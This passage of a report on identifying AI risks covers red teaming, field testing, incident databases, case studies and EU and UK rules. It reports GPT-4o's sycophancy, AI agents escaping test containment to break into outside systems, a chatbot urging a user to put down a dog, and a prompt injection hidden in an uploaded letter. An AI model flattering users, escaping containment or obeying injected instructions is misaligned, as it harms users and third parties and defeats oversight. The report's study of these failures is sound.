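| Broken rules in red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Broken rules in field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Each kind of test produced the highest score once, but the details don't support the conclusion that each one catches risks the others miss.

The television guide's field-testing score is the clearest example. Testers rated its helpfulness, completeness and ability to satisfy them on seven-point scales. It scored 5.00 on each, equivalent to an answer in the middle of the scale, and 1.67 for accuracy. It scored 0 on the question about spoilers, the best possible result, which means that testers typically disagreed strongly that it had revealed any. The highest score for this application therefore reflects testers' lukewarm opinions of the guide more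 than any spoilers it revealed.

The ranking also depends on the choice of average. NIST used the median of those five scores, which is 5.00, while their mean is 3.33. Using the mean would lower the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, and red teaming would then have the highest score, at 3.55, and seem to have found the most risk.

The meal planner's 6.30 is also uncertain because, according to Greenberg and colleagues, the high ratings behind it come from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real meal planning. Each explanation would lead to a different conclusion about which test to trust.

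Some of the annotators' scores also look odd. For irrelevant or excessive information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and between 7.41 and 7.42 in field testing. Three unrelated applications are unlikely to perform so similarly, so these scores may reflect the annotators or the scoring more than the applications.

The scores for broken rules are somewhat more informative. Red teaming scored higher than field testing for all three applications, which isn't surprising because the red teamers were trying to break the rules. But these scores still don't measure how many different kinds of failure each group found.

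NIST (2025) warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each combines a different application with a different task. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore doesn't show that it is riskier than the television guide. Greenberg and colleagues also avoid ranking the models because the scores include no measure of uncertainty. Their examples come from 196 sessions, with only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

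Even these simple rules were hard to apply. In 111 of the 741 cases in one set of annotations, or 15 per cent, annotators couldn't decide whether an application had broken a rule.

### Why the pilot could not compare lists of risks

NIST chose the risks for its ARIA pilot before anyone tested the applications. ARIA's lead told AFCEA, an association for communications and electronics professionals, that the scenarios covered key risks selected from an earlier NIST publication. The pilot's red teamers mostly had to find new ways to trigger these known risks, although GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* calls red teaming a tool for "uncovering the unknown".

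NIST also asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario and, if so, what those results were. The answers don't count towards the published scores, but they could be more useful than all the scores to someone listing a system's risks.

The pilot also didn't include an impact assessment. Schwartz and colleagues define societal impact assessment as work that helps people understand possible harms in a particular setting, including from the view of those affected. They hoped ARIA would fill gaps in such assessments by studying how people use AI, but their plan includes only the three kinds of test. None of these is like asking a dietitian, before anyone builds the meal planner, how it might harm someone with an eating disorder.

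The pilot could therefore compare ways of measuring risks that had already been identified, but not ways of identifying them. Field testing also can't replace impact assessment, because it can show how 19 people react to a chatbot but not how the chatbot affects people who never use it, such as tenants waiting for the council's telephone desk.

### Public exercises

Some organisers try to broaden the search by inviting the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in late 2024. The first, for NIST's pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. For the second, held at a security conference, the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first. These testers attacked office software from four providers,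 looking for six categories of risk. The third covered cultural bias in nine Asia-Pacific countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues hoped to avoid two weaknesses of in-house red teaming. Company teams may lack diversity, and they may prefer the developer's categories of harm to those that users would choose. Inviting the public helps more with diversity than with the choice of categories. In the NIST exercise, members of the public still worked on subjects the organisers had chosen, which were spoilers, diets and travel.

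The organisers of the conference exercise asked testers to judge how useful the six categories were, which could reveal a missing category. But choosing testers by their earlier scores favours people who are good at breaking rules, and they may not be the most likely to notice a harm the rules don't cover.

Kennedy and colleagues call the results meaningful but don't say how many findings any of the three exercises produced. Several of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence, so their favourable view of its method needs independent support. The public exercise at DEF CON produced a count, but its many leaked card numbers all belonged to one class of risk.

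CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* shows how such counts grow. The winner describes asking a chatbot to summarise an "AI Sanitation Bill" for food trucks. No such bill exists, but the chatbot described one in the Nevada legislature and gave it a number. The winner found eight prompts that reliably produced false legal information and was tempted to look for more, but the model responded too slowly. With a faster model, the list might have grown to 20 prompts, all showing the same class of risk.

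Prizes can attract far more people. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, says thousands took part in its challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute and that it shared $171,800 among 161 winners. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents such contests as a way to learn how secure AI systems are under attack. They are well suited to that purpose, but a competitor who wants a prize has little reason to spend a week on a harm that the judges may not recognise.

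### What employers let red teams find

Professional red teams have other constraints. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming or related tasks, including in-house testers, outside contractors, product managers and researchers. Ren, Cheon and Li report that some subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, and that teams lacked user-centred methods. They partly blame resistance to change and inertia within organisations.

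Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, along with research on the product's future users. A tester who first sees the council's chatbot a week before launch can still get a data leak fixed, but if she objects to closing the telephone desk, her manager may well tell her that her objection isn't a red-team finding.

Ren and colleagues draw on research into organisations to warn that red teaming can also become a compliance exercise, in which company staff focus on following the process instead of looking for real risks. For example, a team asked to show that a chatbot refuses forbidden requests may do so without ever testing it on ordinary questions, such as one about housing benefit.

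These interviews explain why a red team might miss risks, but can't show how many it misses. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers found some participants through others, who may have suggested people with similar complaints. Teams with more experience or authority might have fewer of these problems. The interviews also aren't evidence that impact assessments avoid the same pressures, since assessors have managers and deadlines too.

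### What red teams disclose

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, found that exercises varied widely in their purpose, the systems they covered, the people and resources involved, and what happened to the results. Without reporting standards, it was hard to tell what a team had looked for. Ren and colleagues point out that companies also have a strong reason to keep results private, since publishing them could damage their reputation.

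Disclosure has since improved in some places. NIST published its prompts, instructions to testers, questionnaires and the scores behind its three totals. Outsiders can therefore check how much the television guide's result depends on NIST's choice of average.

Smaller organisations have also begun to publish summaries. *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), from the US research organisation NORC, covers tests of an assistant for people who care for older adults. It describes red teamers as independent evaluators, but all five testers were NORC staff. They included public health researchers and people without technical backgrounds, which probably widened the search. Because the summary lists their roles, readers can see that the group might have missed problems a carer would have noticed.

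Testers still have no common format for reporting results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. In September, NIST followed it with a manual on planning evaluations like the ARIA pilot. Both could make reports easier to understand. But by design, the draft lets each organisation choose tests that suit its own aims, so two companies could follow it and still publish results that readers can't compare.

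### Failures that nobody triggered

A successful attack is very good evidence that a risk is real. Such attacks showed that the video service had a flaw and that the image model followed instructions it should have refused. But Microsoft can't tell from the successful attacks in its 80 operations how many failures its testers never triggered, and publishing more of those attacks wouldn't help much.

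The ARIA dialogues could give a partial answer. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* includes a plan to release anonymised dialogues after each evaluation series. Researchers could sort the failures into kinds, then count the kinds that only red teamers or only field testers encountered. They could also describe the seven applications to assessors who had not seen the dialogues, and check which failures the assessors predicted. This test would be limited, because assessors would get no credit for predicting a real harm that never came up in a dialogue.

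The pilot could not have revealed harms that develop over repeated sessions. Schwartz and colleagues required that NIST be able to reset every application to the same starting state, and they left it to future evaluations to study how an application's behaviour towards a user changes over time. A meal planner that encouraged an anxious user to eat slightly less each week could have passed every test in the pilot, because it would have treated each session as her first.

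## Predicted risks compared with what went wrong

Once people start using AI systems, reports of harm can be compared with the risks that developers and researchers expected. If their lists concentrate on bias while many of the reports concern fraud, they may have focused on the wrong risks. Two studies from 2025 examined hundreds of reported incidents to look for mismatches like this. Neither can show which tests or assessments a particular developer carried out, so only individual cases can explain why a problem wasn't prevented.

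### Three lists of AI risks

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared three public sources. The first was the model cards on Hugging Face, from which they compiled 2,863 distinct risks described by the models' developers. The second was the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The third was the AI Incident Database, where contributors submit news reports of harm and volunteer editors review them. In January 2025 it held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 media reports.

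GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the risks from the model cards and sorted both the risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. Its labels matched human labels for 84 per cent of a sample of 50 risks, and matched the repository's own labels 83 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches involved risks that fit two categories, such as false information that is also discriminatory. Differences of two or three percentage points in the table therefore mean little.

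| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
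| Social, economic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Discrimination and system failures account for 82 per cent of the risks mentioned on developers' model cards and 51 per cent of the incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems, though their focus was rather narrow. Researchers paid much more attention to privacy, over-reliance and effects on society, which make up 37 per cent of the risks they listed but only 13 per cent of the incidents.

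If the incidents are a fair guide, both groups gave too little weight to malicious use and misinformation, which together make up 35 per cent of incidents, 22 per cent of the researchers' list and 14 per cent of the model-card mentions. The gap is widest for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which account for nearly 15 per cent of incidents but less than 5 per cent of the researchers' list and about 2 per cent of the model-card mentions. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. That may be part of the explanation, but the use of voice-imitation programs for fraud probably surprised few people.

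These percentages measure emphasis, and a list can underemphasise a risk without missing it. All three sources have entries in all seven categories, so each would count as complete if judged only by these broad classes. If 10 of a list's 100 entries are about fraud and someone adds 100 about bias, the share for fraud falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but the list still includes every risk it did before. Underweighting matters more for a developer who uses the number of entries under each heading to decide where to spend the testing budget.

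The developers' percentages, in the first column of the table, also partly reflect which warnings people copy. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, 85 per cent said nothing substantial in it, usually because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates, and Rao and colleagues calculated the percentages from all of these instead of from the 2,863 distinct risks. A warning that a thousand developers copied along with a popular model could therefore count a thousand times. Rao and colleagues counted each incident only once, however many newspapers covered it, although they defend including duplicate warnings on the grounds that the same risk or harm can also appear in several research papers or news reports.

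It is also hard to say when a model card has predicted a harm. Some entries are very specific, such as one about a bias towards female anime characters, but others, such as "makes mistakes", would be true of any model. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", and Rao and colleagues describe an incident in which swindlers used deepfake videos (realistic fakes of real people) to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The warning could be counted as a prediction of this kind of harm, but it was probably too vague for anyone to know what to prevent.

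### Poor substitutes for the two methods

The model cards resemble a red team's list in some ways, and the MIT repository resembles an impact assessment. Developers build and test their models, and many of their warnings describe behaviour that a user could observe, such as poor results on texts over a certain length. Researchers, like impact assessors, think about jobs, inequality and people who never use the system. The pattern in the table is roughly what one would expect if people find technical failures by testing and social ones by reflection.

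However, a developer can write a model card without any red teaming. Red teams imitate attackers, so a list from a real red team would surely devote more than 4 per cent of its entries to malicious use. The model cards therefore differ most from red teaming on malicious use, which is also where developers seem to have done worst.

The repository is also a poor substitute for an impact assessment. It covers the risks of AI in general, including those from systems far more powerful than any in use when researchers described them, while an assessor examines one system, its purpose and the people around it. The city council's assessors would have no reason to mention engineered viruses in their report on a housing-benefit chatbot, but they should cover the telephone desk, which would not appear on any general list. The repository is better evidence of what assessors find in the reference lists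 they consult. An assessor who relied on it would see plenty about power and inequality and comparatively little about scams.

The sources also cover different things. Model cards describe models, and 62 per cent of those on Hugging Face are language models, while incidents involve whole products and sometimes machines. In one incident, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, a risk that a developer of language models could not reasonably be expected to list.

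The comparison also changed between 2022 and 2024. The share of developers' mentions that concerned malicious use rose fourfold and the share that concerned privacy and security rose sixfold, perhaps because more models had begun to handle pictures and sound. The study is good evidence that people in different positions worry about different things, and it gives both red teams and assessors a reason to look harder for fraud. It doesn't show whether red teams or assessors would find more risks in the same product.

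### Harm to people who never used the system

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined who was harmed in 499 incidents involving generative AI, drawn from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Two researchers read the incidents and recorded, for each one, up to two kinds of harm, up to two groups who suffered it, and every failure that seemed to have contributed.

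Most incidents harmed someone who had not chosen to interact with the AI system. Typical victims were people whose faces appeared in fake pornography and companies that lost money to a faked recording of an executive. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40 per cent. People who did use the systems were most often harmed by hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Several lawyers, for example, presented a court with cases that a chatbot had invented.

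An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, the vast majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system. Generative AI may well be different, since it mainly produces things that users can send to other people. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, so some of the difference could come from the method.

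This matters for red teaming because a tester usually takes the user's position, so she notices if the council's chatbot insults her. But if it writes a convincing letter that a swindler later uses to cheat a pensioner, the conversation itself looks successful, and she has to imagine the pensioner. A red team with a good threat model will do this. An impact assessor has less excuse for forgetting, because the assessment form usually includes a question about who else the system could affect.

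Red teams put much of their effort into adversarial prompts, which trick a model into breaking its rules. Li and colleagues found that weakness against such prompts contributed to only 19 incidents, and failed safety features to 13. One possible reason is that red teaming worked, and developers had already blocked the worst tricks it found. Another is that many malicious users don't need a trick. Where reports named the tool behind a fake nude image, it was built on a freely available model that people could use however they wanted. The incident reports aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both are probably partly true.

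By reading incident reports, Li and colleagues also found a kind of harm that they had not found in earlier lists. Several magazines had received so many poor stories written by AI that their editors could not cope and closed submissions. The researchers called this "overburdening ecosystems" and found 26 examples. A red team could easily miss it, because one dull story is not alarming and the harm comes from thousands of people sending such stories to the same editor. Someone doing an impact assessment might have thought of it, but the researchers found it through what amounts to an environmental scan.

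### What reaches an incident database

All these figures depend on what people report. Both studies use the AI Incident Database, so they don't independently confirm each other, and both are biased towards cases that attract attention.

Uneven news coverage can badly distort this comparison. Suppose that AI systems cause 100 frauds in a year and 900 cases in which someone loses a benefit without finding out why. If newspapers report 30 per cent of the frauds and 1 per cent of the lost benefits, a database built from the news contains 30 frauds and 9 lost benefits. Fraud makes up 77 per cent of the database but only 10 per cent of the actual cases. Anyone who judged a risk inventory against that database would mark down an assessor who had concentrated on lost benefits.

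Li and colleagues expect the press to over-report sensational and easily understood harms such as deepfakes. They expect it to under-report problems in the design of AI systems, because companies have little reason to publicise what they find in their own tests. Secret use of AI at work or university also tends to go unreported. When a report didn't say whether anyone had come to harm, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the dog could have lived.

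Slow harms are missing for the more basic reason that both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that the event is sudden. The gradual devaluation of human artists and the loss to the council's discouraged tenants did not happen on a particular date.

This affects how to read the finding that researchers' favoured topics account for under 15 per cent of incidents. Social, economic and environmental harms make up 18 per cent of the researchers' list and less than 4 per cent of incidents, but a database of sudden events is worst at recording these harms. Rao and colleagues accept this and describe the researchers' focus on such harms as forward-looking. That is reasonable but generous, because the data would look the same if the researchers were worrying about things that won't happen. Only a different kind of record, such as surveys of the same people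 over several years, could show which explanation is right.

Individual cases avoid some of these problems because they sometimes include an account of the checks done beforehand. The four below involve a chatbot, an image generator, a welfare model and AI agents under test. All four became known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often any method succeeds.

### GPT-4o's flattery

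In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

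The update had gone through several checks. Automated tests measured the model's personality and its abilities in areas such as mathematics and coding. Staff experts spent time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered sensitive questions about subjects such as suicide. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version so that the company could compare their reactions with reactions to the old one.

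OpenAI says that it red-teams its most advanced models and risky new products, but it does not say that it red-teamed this update, so the case is weak evidence about red teaming. The most similar check was the expert testing, which was open-ended but not especially adversarial. It came nearest to catching the problem, as some experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good and users in the trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

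The trial, a kind of field testing, failed to detect the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. But OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures for judging the trial. A model that flatters people will tend to do well on such a measure, so the trial was likely to favour a sycophantic model. In a passage posted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

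OpenAI already knew about this kind of risk. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Other researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test that an update had to pass before release, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. A risk inventory compiled from everything OpenAI's staff knew would have included sycophancy. A more complete list might have made no difference, because the failure came later, when the company decided what to measure and which warnings to believe.

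OpenAI settled the question after watching real use for two days. According to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. With that many users, someone will run into almost any common fault very quickly, so release is an extremely effective test, though a rather unfair one.

An impact assessment might have drawn attention to people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says had become much more common than a year earlier and had not been one of its main concerns. Red teams seem to overlook this use too, since few of the red-team conversations in Weidinger and colleagues' comparison were about advice. An assessor could have found out by asking what people used the product for, and so could someone scanning public discussion of it. The assessor would then have had good reason to ask what happens when an unhappy person gets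 nothing but agreement. But she couldn't have known that this particular update would make the model more agreeable unless somebody talked to it.

### Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could type a short request to have Grok alter photographs of real people, and many used it to make them appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

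Outsiders revealed much of the scale of the problem. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, which collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over about a week at the end of December. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of them, so making such images was a common use of the product. Of these images, 81 per cent showed people who appeared to be women, and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The last figure is an estimate, because another AI model judged the ages.

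The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it had sent the Commission a report on those risks before release. Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation, partly into whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes.

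Press reports differ on how much X had done to assess Grok's risks. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that X made no risk assessment before it integrated Grok. To Vima's *EU launches probe into Musk's Grok AI over illegal content*, citing Reuters, reports that the EU had evidence that X had not carried out an *adequate* one. If X made no assessment, the case shows what can happen when a company skips the method, but not how well the method works. If X made a poor one, the case would be an example of impact assessment missing a risk, and we would need to know what the assessors had written. The Commission's investigation is also not a finding against X, and in December 2026 Vergnolle still described it as a test of whether regulators could enforce the law.

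None of these accounts describes what red teaming took place, either. Users needed only a photograph and a few words to provoke the failure, so it took no expertise. A red team allowed to test image editing would very probably have found it in an afternoon. Perhaps nobody tested it, or perhaps someone did and the company released the feature anyway. The second would be a failure of management rather than of risk identification, as with GPT-4o, and much less forgivable.

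A scan would have found the risk too. The 499 incidents that Li and colleagues published before the scandal include 46 in which someone used generative AI to sexualise a person. Grok's setting was new, because anyone on X could make such an image and post it from the same account, showing it to the victim and everyone else at once. Ziosi and colleagues complain that AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and look less systematically at where and how people will use it. Someone who tested Grok's image model by itself could have learned that it would undress people, but might not have predicted how many users would ask it to.

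On 14 January, X announced that xAI had restricted image editing, including by blocking users in places where such pictures are illegal. To Vima reported that the EU said this did not fully remove the risks. Other companies have meanwhile been adding risks to their assessments. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most large platforms treated AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 risk assessments, but by 2026 were considering generative AI under every kind of harm. Google, for example, added unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Assessments updated in response to the news will become more complete every year, but they will usually add new risks a year late.

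### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam took great care in developing Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation for fraud or error, but the project still failed. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported in a joint 2025 investigation that the city took advice from outside experts, consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, and kept characteristics such as nationality out of the model's data.

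The city also tested for bias. An early version of the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so its developers gave different weights to the cases it learned from, and the gap shrank. But in a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model was biased against Dutch citizens and women. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

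Everyone involved knew that bias was a major risk, but neither the assessment nor the tests revealed which new applicants the model would treat unfairly. One likely reason is that the model was trained on past investigations, and the people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate weren't a random sample of later applicants. The pilot revealed the pattern because it ran the model on new applicants.

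The welfare recipients had instead objected to the project itself. Measuring bias could not have resolved their objection, because even a perfectly unbiased model would treat people who ask for help as suspects. A red team would have had no reason to record this objection. Consultation revealed it at once, but the city continued with the project anyway.

Amsterdam is an odd kind of failure, since the pilot did its job by showing whom the model's mistakes harmed. The case is known in detail because the city was unusually open with journalists. A less careful city could have bought a similar model, skipped the pilot and never discovered whom it was harming, and its case would then be missing from any collection of failures.

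### When the test causes the harm

Testing an AI system for risks can also create risks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take a series of actions without help, had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The agents were being tested for hacking ability and were not yet working for any customer. The barriers meant to keep them inside the test had failed or had never been set up properly.

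The usual methods are poorly suited to finding the risk that a test itself will cause harm. An impact assessment starts from how people will use a product after release, so it can miss harm that occurs during earlier testing. A red team looks for what the system could do to others, but generally assumes that the test is harmless. That is true for most products. For example, getting a chatbot to insult a tester hurts nobody. But testing whether an agent can attack a computer network requires giving it tools and a target, and the more capable the agent is, the more safety depends on how well it is contained.

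The barriers were there because this class of risk had been anticipated, but the developers had not identified the particular route an agent would take past them. They could have looked for it by treating the evaluation as a release, with its own assessment of who could get hurt, and by attacking the barriers before putting a capable agent behind them.

The incidents also show that a record of past harm can be misleading. In January 2025, the AI Incident Database contained eight incidents in the category that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, less than 1 per cent of the total. The researchers' repository gave that category 5 per cent of its entries. Anyone who had used the database to correct the researchers' priorities would have given less weight to the risk of AI systems breaking into computers. About eighteen months later, some AI systems did break into computers.

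Ordinary tests can cause harm on a smaller scale. When the council's red team uses a script to try 5,000 claim numbers, each successful attempt shows a tester a real tenant's private details, unless the council has first replaced its case records with invented ones.

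## How developers and regulators combine the methods

Developers can use each method to improve the others throughout a project. If the council had assessed its own test before running it, for example, someone would probably have asked whose details the script might expose. Impact assessors can tell red teamers whom a failure would hurt, and can learn from them about failures that nobody had imagined. Several official texts now call for developers to use more than one method, but they give less guidance on how to pass findings from one to the next.

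### Following one risk through the sequence

A scan is a sensible first step because it is cheap and doesn't require a working system. It gives the council a list of candidate risks, and assessors then work out which could arise in this service and whom they would affect. Once there is a prototype, red teamers try to trigger the risks that testing can reveal and look for new ones. After release, staff monitor complaints, incidents and changes to the model, and revisit the list when they find something new.

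Suppose the council learns from the report about the hospital chatbot that its own chatbot might invent an income limit. The assessors realise that this would do most harm to tenants whose income is close to the real limit, so the red team asks 300 questions about such incomes. It gets 12 wrong answers, 11 of them about couples who claim jointly. Nobody had considered joint claims, so the council adds them to its inventory. After release, an officer checks a sample of couples' conversations each month.

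This works only if each group passes on more than the name of a risk. If the assessors had just written "misinformation", the red team might have spent its time getting the chatbot to make false claims about vaccines. The red team needed to know which tenants were at risk and how a wrong answer would harm them. In return, the assessors need the exact prompts and replies, and the version of the chatbot tested, because the supplier may have changed the model since.

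Some findings need a second assessment. When a tester shows that an instruction hidden in an uploaded letter can change the rent on the draft form, the engineers have a security flaw to fix. An assessor might add that landlords write many of these letters and could gain from a higher figure, and that the council might then accuse the tenant of fraud. The tester could easily have missed the accusation, since it happens weeks later and to someone who did nothing wrong.

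Ofcom's discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) describes a similar link between the methods. Red teams can take their targets from a company's own risk assessments, users' complaints or regulations. In one example, a social media platform plans to add a chatbot that children may use. Before attacking the chatbot, the platform's staff study past cases in which similar chatbots produced pornography, and ask civil society groups how children usually come across it. They then use the findings of this scan to word their prompts.

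The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which came out in September for public-sector teams, connects the steps through a workbook. Teams answer questions in nine categories, including finance, fairness and security. They record each risk, score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and keep track of who is responsible for it. The guidance suggests using stress tests and past incidents to look for more risks, and reassessing the risks after early trial releases or updates to the underlying model.

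Some of the toolkit's questions are only about whether the team has considered a subject, such as the cost of harmful errors, so a team could truthfully answer yes without listing any risks. The Government Digital Service has a more promising idea. It encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Service. One department's red-team finding could then turn up in another's scan, which would save both of them work.

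### What gets lost between the steps

An inventory should keep every risk and mark each one as confirmed, tested but not triggered, or untested. Suppose the council's list has 40 risks, and the red team has time to test 15 and triggers 6. A manager who wants a tidy report may keep only those 6, dropping 34 entries, including 25 that nobody tested. Some of those 25 will be chronic harms, which the red team could not have triggered.

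Red teaming done last comes too late to change the plan and leaves the assessors no time to think about what the findings mean. For example, if the team discovers on Thursday that a landlord could exploit the upload feature of a council's chatbot, and the chatbot opens to the public on Monday, the council will probably fix the feature without asking who else writes letters for tenants.

Even an early finding may never reach the risk inventory. An engineer might block the prompt and close the ticket, and a year later a colleague might build a telephone version with the same weakness. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after red teaming, and that some skip this step because they are eager to release the product. Fixes can also fail. NewsGuard research cited by Ofcom found that five months after OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their safeguards,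 their chatbots were producing as many false narratives as before. A closed ticket is therefore a poor reason to remove a risk from the inventory.

Firms also decide that some findings don't matter. One expert told Ofcom that they are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after a long exchange, such as one of more than 20 turns, because ordinary users seldom talk for that long. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but firms should still record the weakness, because people's habits change and a lonely person may well send a chatbot 20 messages in an evening.

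Even when a finding reaches the list of risks, developers may estimate the risk poorly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests of a model's abilities measure what it can do, not how much risk it poses. They add that developers have little guidance on how to use the results in a wider estimate of risk.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly the large-scale dangers that such models could create. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how they can do so.

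Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act's rules are binding. The Commission could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a Portuguese agency's reprint of the Commission's announcement.

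Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a developer lists the risks that its model could pose. It starts from the types of risk in an appendix and considers outside information, what it knows about this model and similar ones (which should include serious incidents and near misses), and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office. The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk to decide which are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also include the risks that the Code specifies.

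Measure 3.1 covers the outside information, which the Code calls "model-independent". Its examples include web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases and forecasts of general trends. Together these make up an environmental scan, though the Code doesn't use that term. The one exception among the examples is a review of the model's training data, which requires the developer to examine its own work.

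The Code has no separate step called an impact assessment, but parts of it resemble one. Under Measure 2.2, developers write scenarios for each systemic risk. The recitals recognise the importance of involving civil society and other affected groups in understanding a model's effects. They also say that the safety chapter applies to models, not systems, although developers should consider software that others can foreseeably build the model into. The council's supplier might therefore have to consider chatbots connected to private records, but wouldn't have to consider this council's telephone desk.

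The *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial guide from the Future of Life Institute, lists model testing (Measure 3.2) as one of five elements of risk analysis. Formally, then, a developer tests for risks that it has already identified. A sample framework based on the Code from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which would give a team a good chance of finding a risk missing from its list.

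The Code does provide ways for such a risk to get back onto the list. When developers compile the list, they take account of what they know about the model, which could include red-team results, though Measure 2.1 doesn't mention them. Under Measure 1.2, they also run lighter tests throughout the model's life and monitor it after release. Depending on the results, they may need to widen the assessment or repeat the full process. These provisions rely on developers being conscientious, because a careless one could red-team only the risks on its original list and still claim to have followed the steps in order.

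CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must repeat the process until all identified risks are at an acceptable level. A risk that developers haven't identified therefore can't delay a release.

### Other official texts

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, such as councils, and some other organisations to assess how certain high-risk AI systems could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using them. The EU has postponed this duty, so in late 2026 many of the organisations using AI in public services did not yet have to assess its effects on the public, although the developers of the most advanced models already had to test them.

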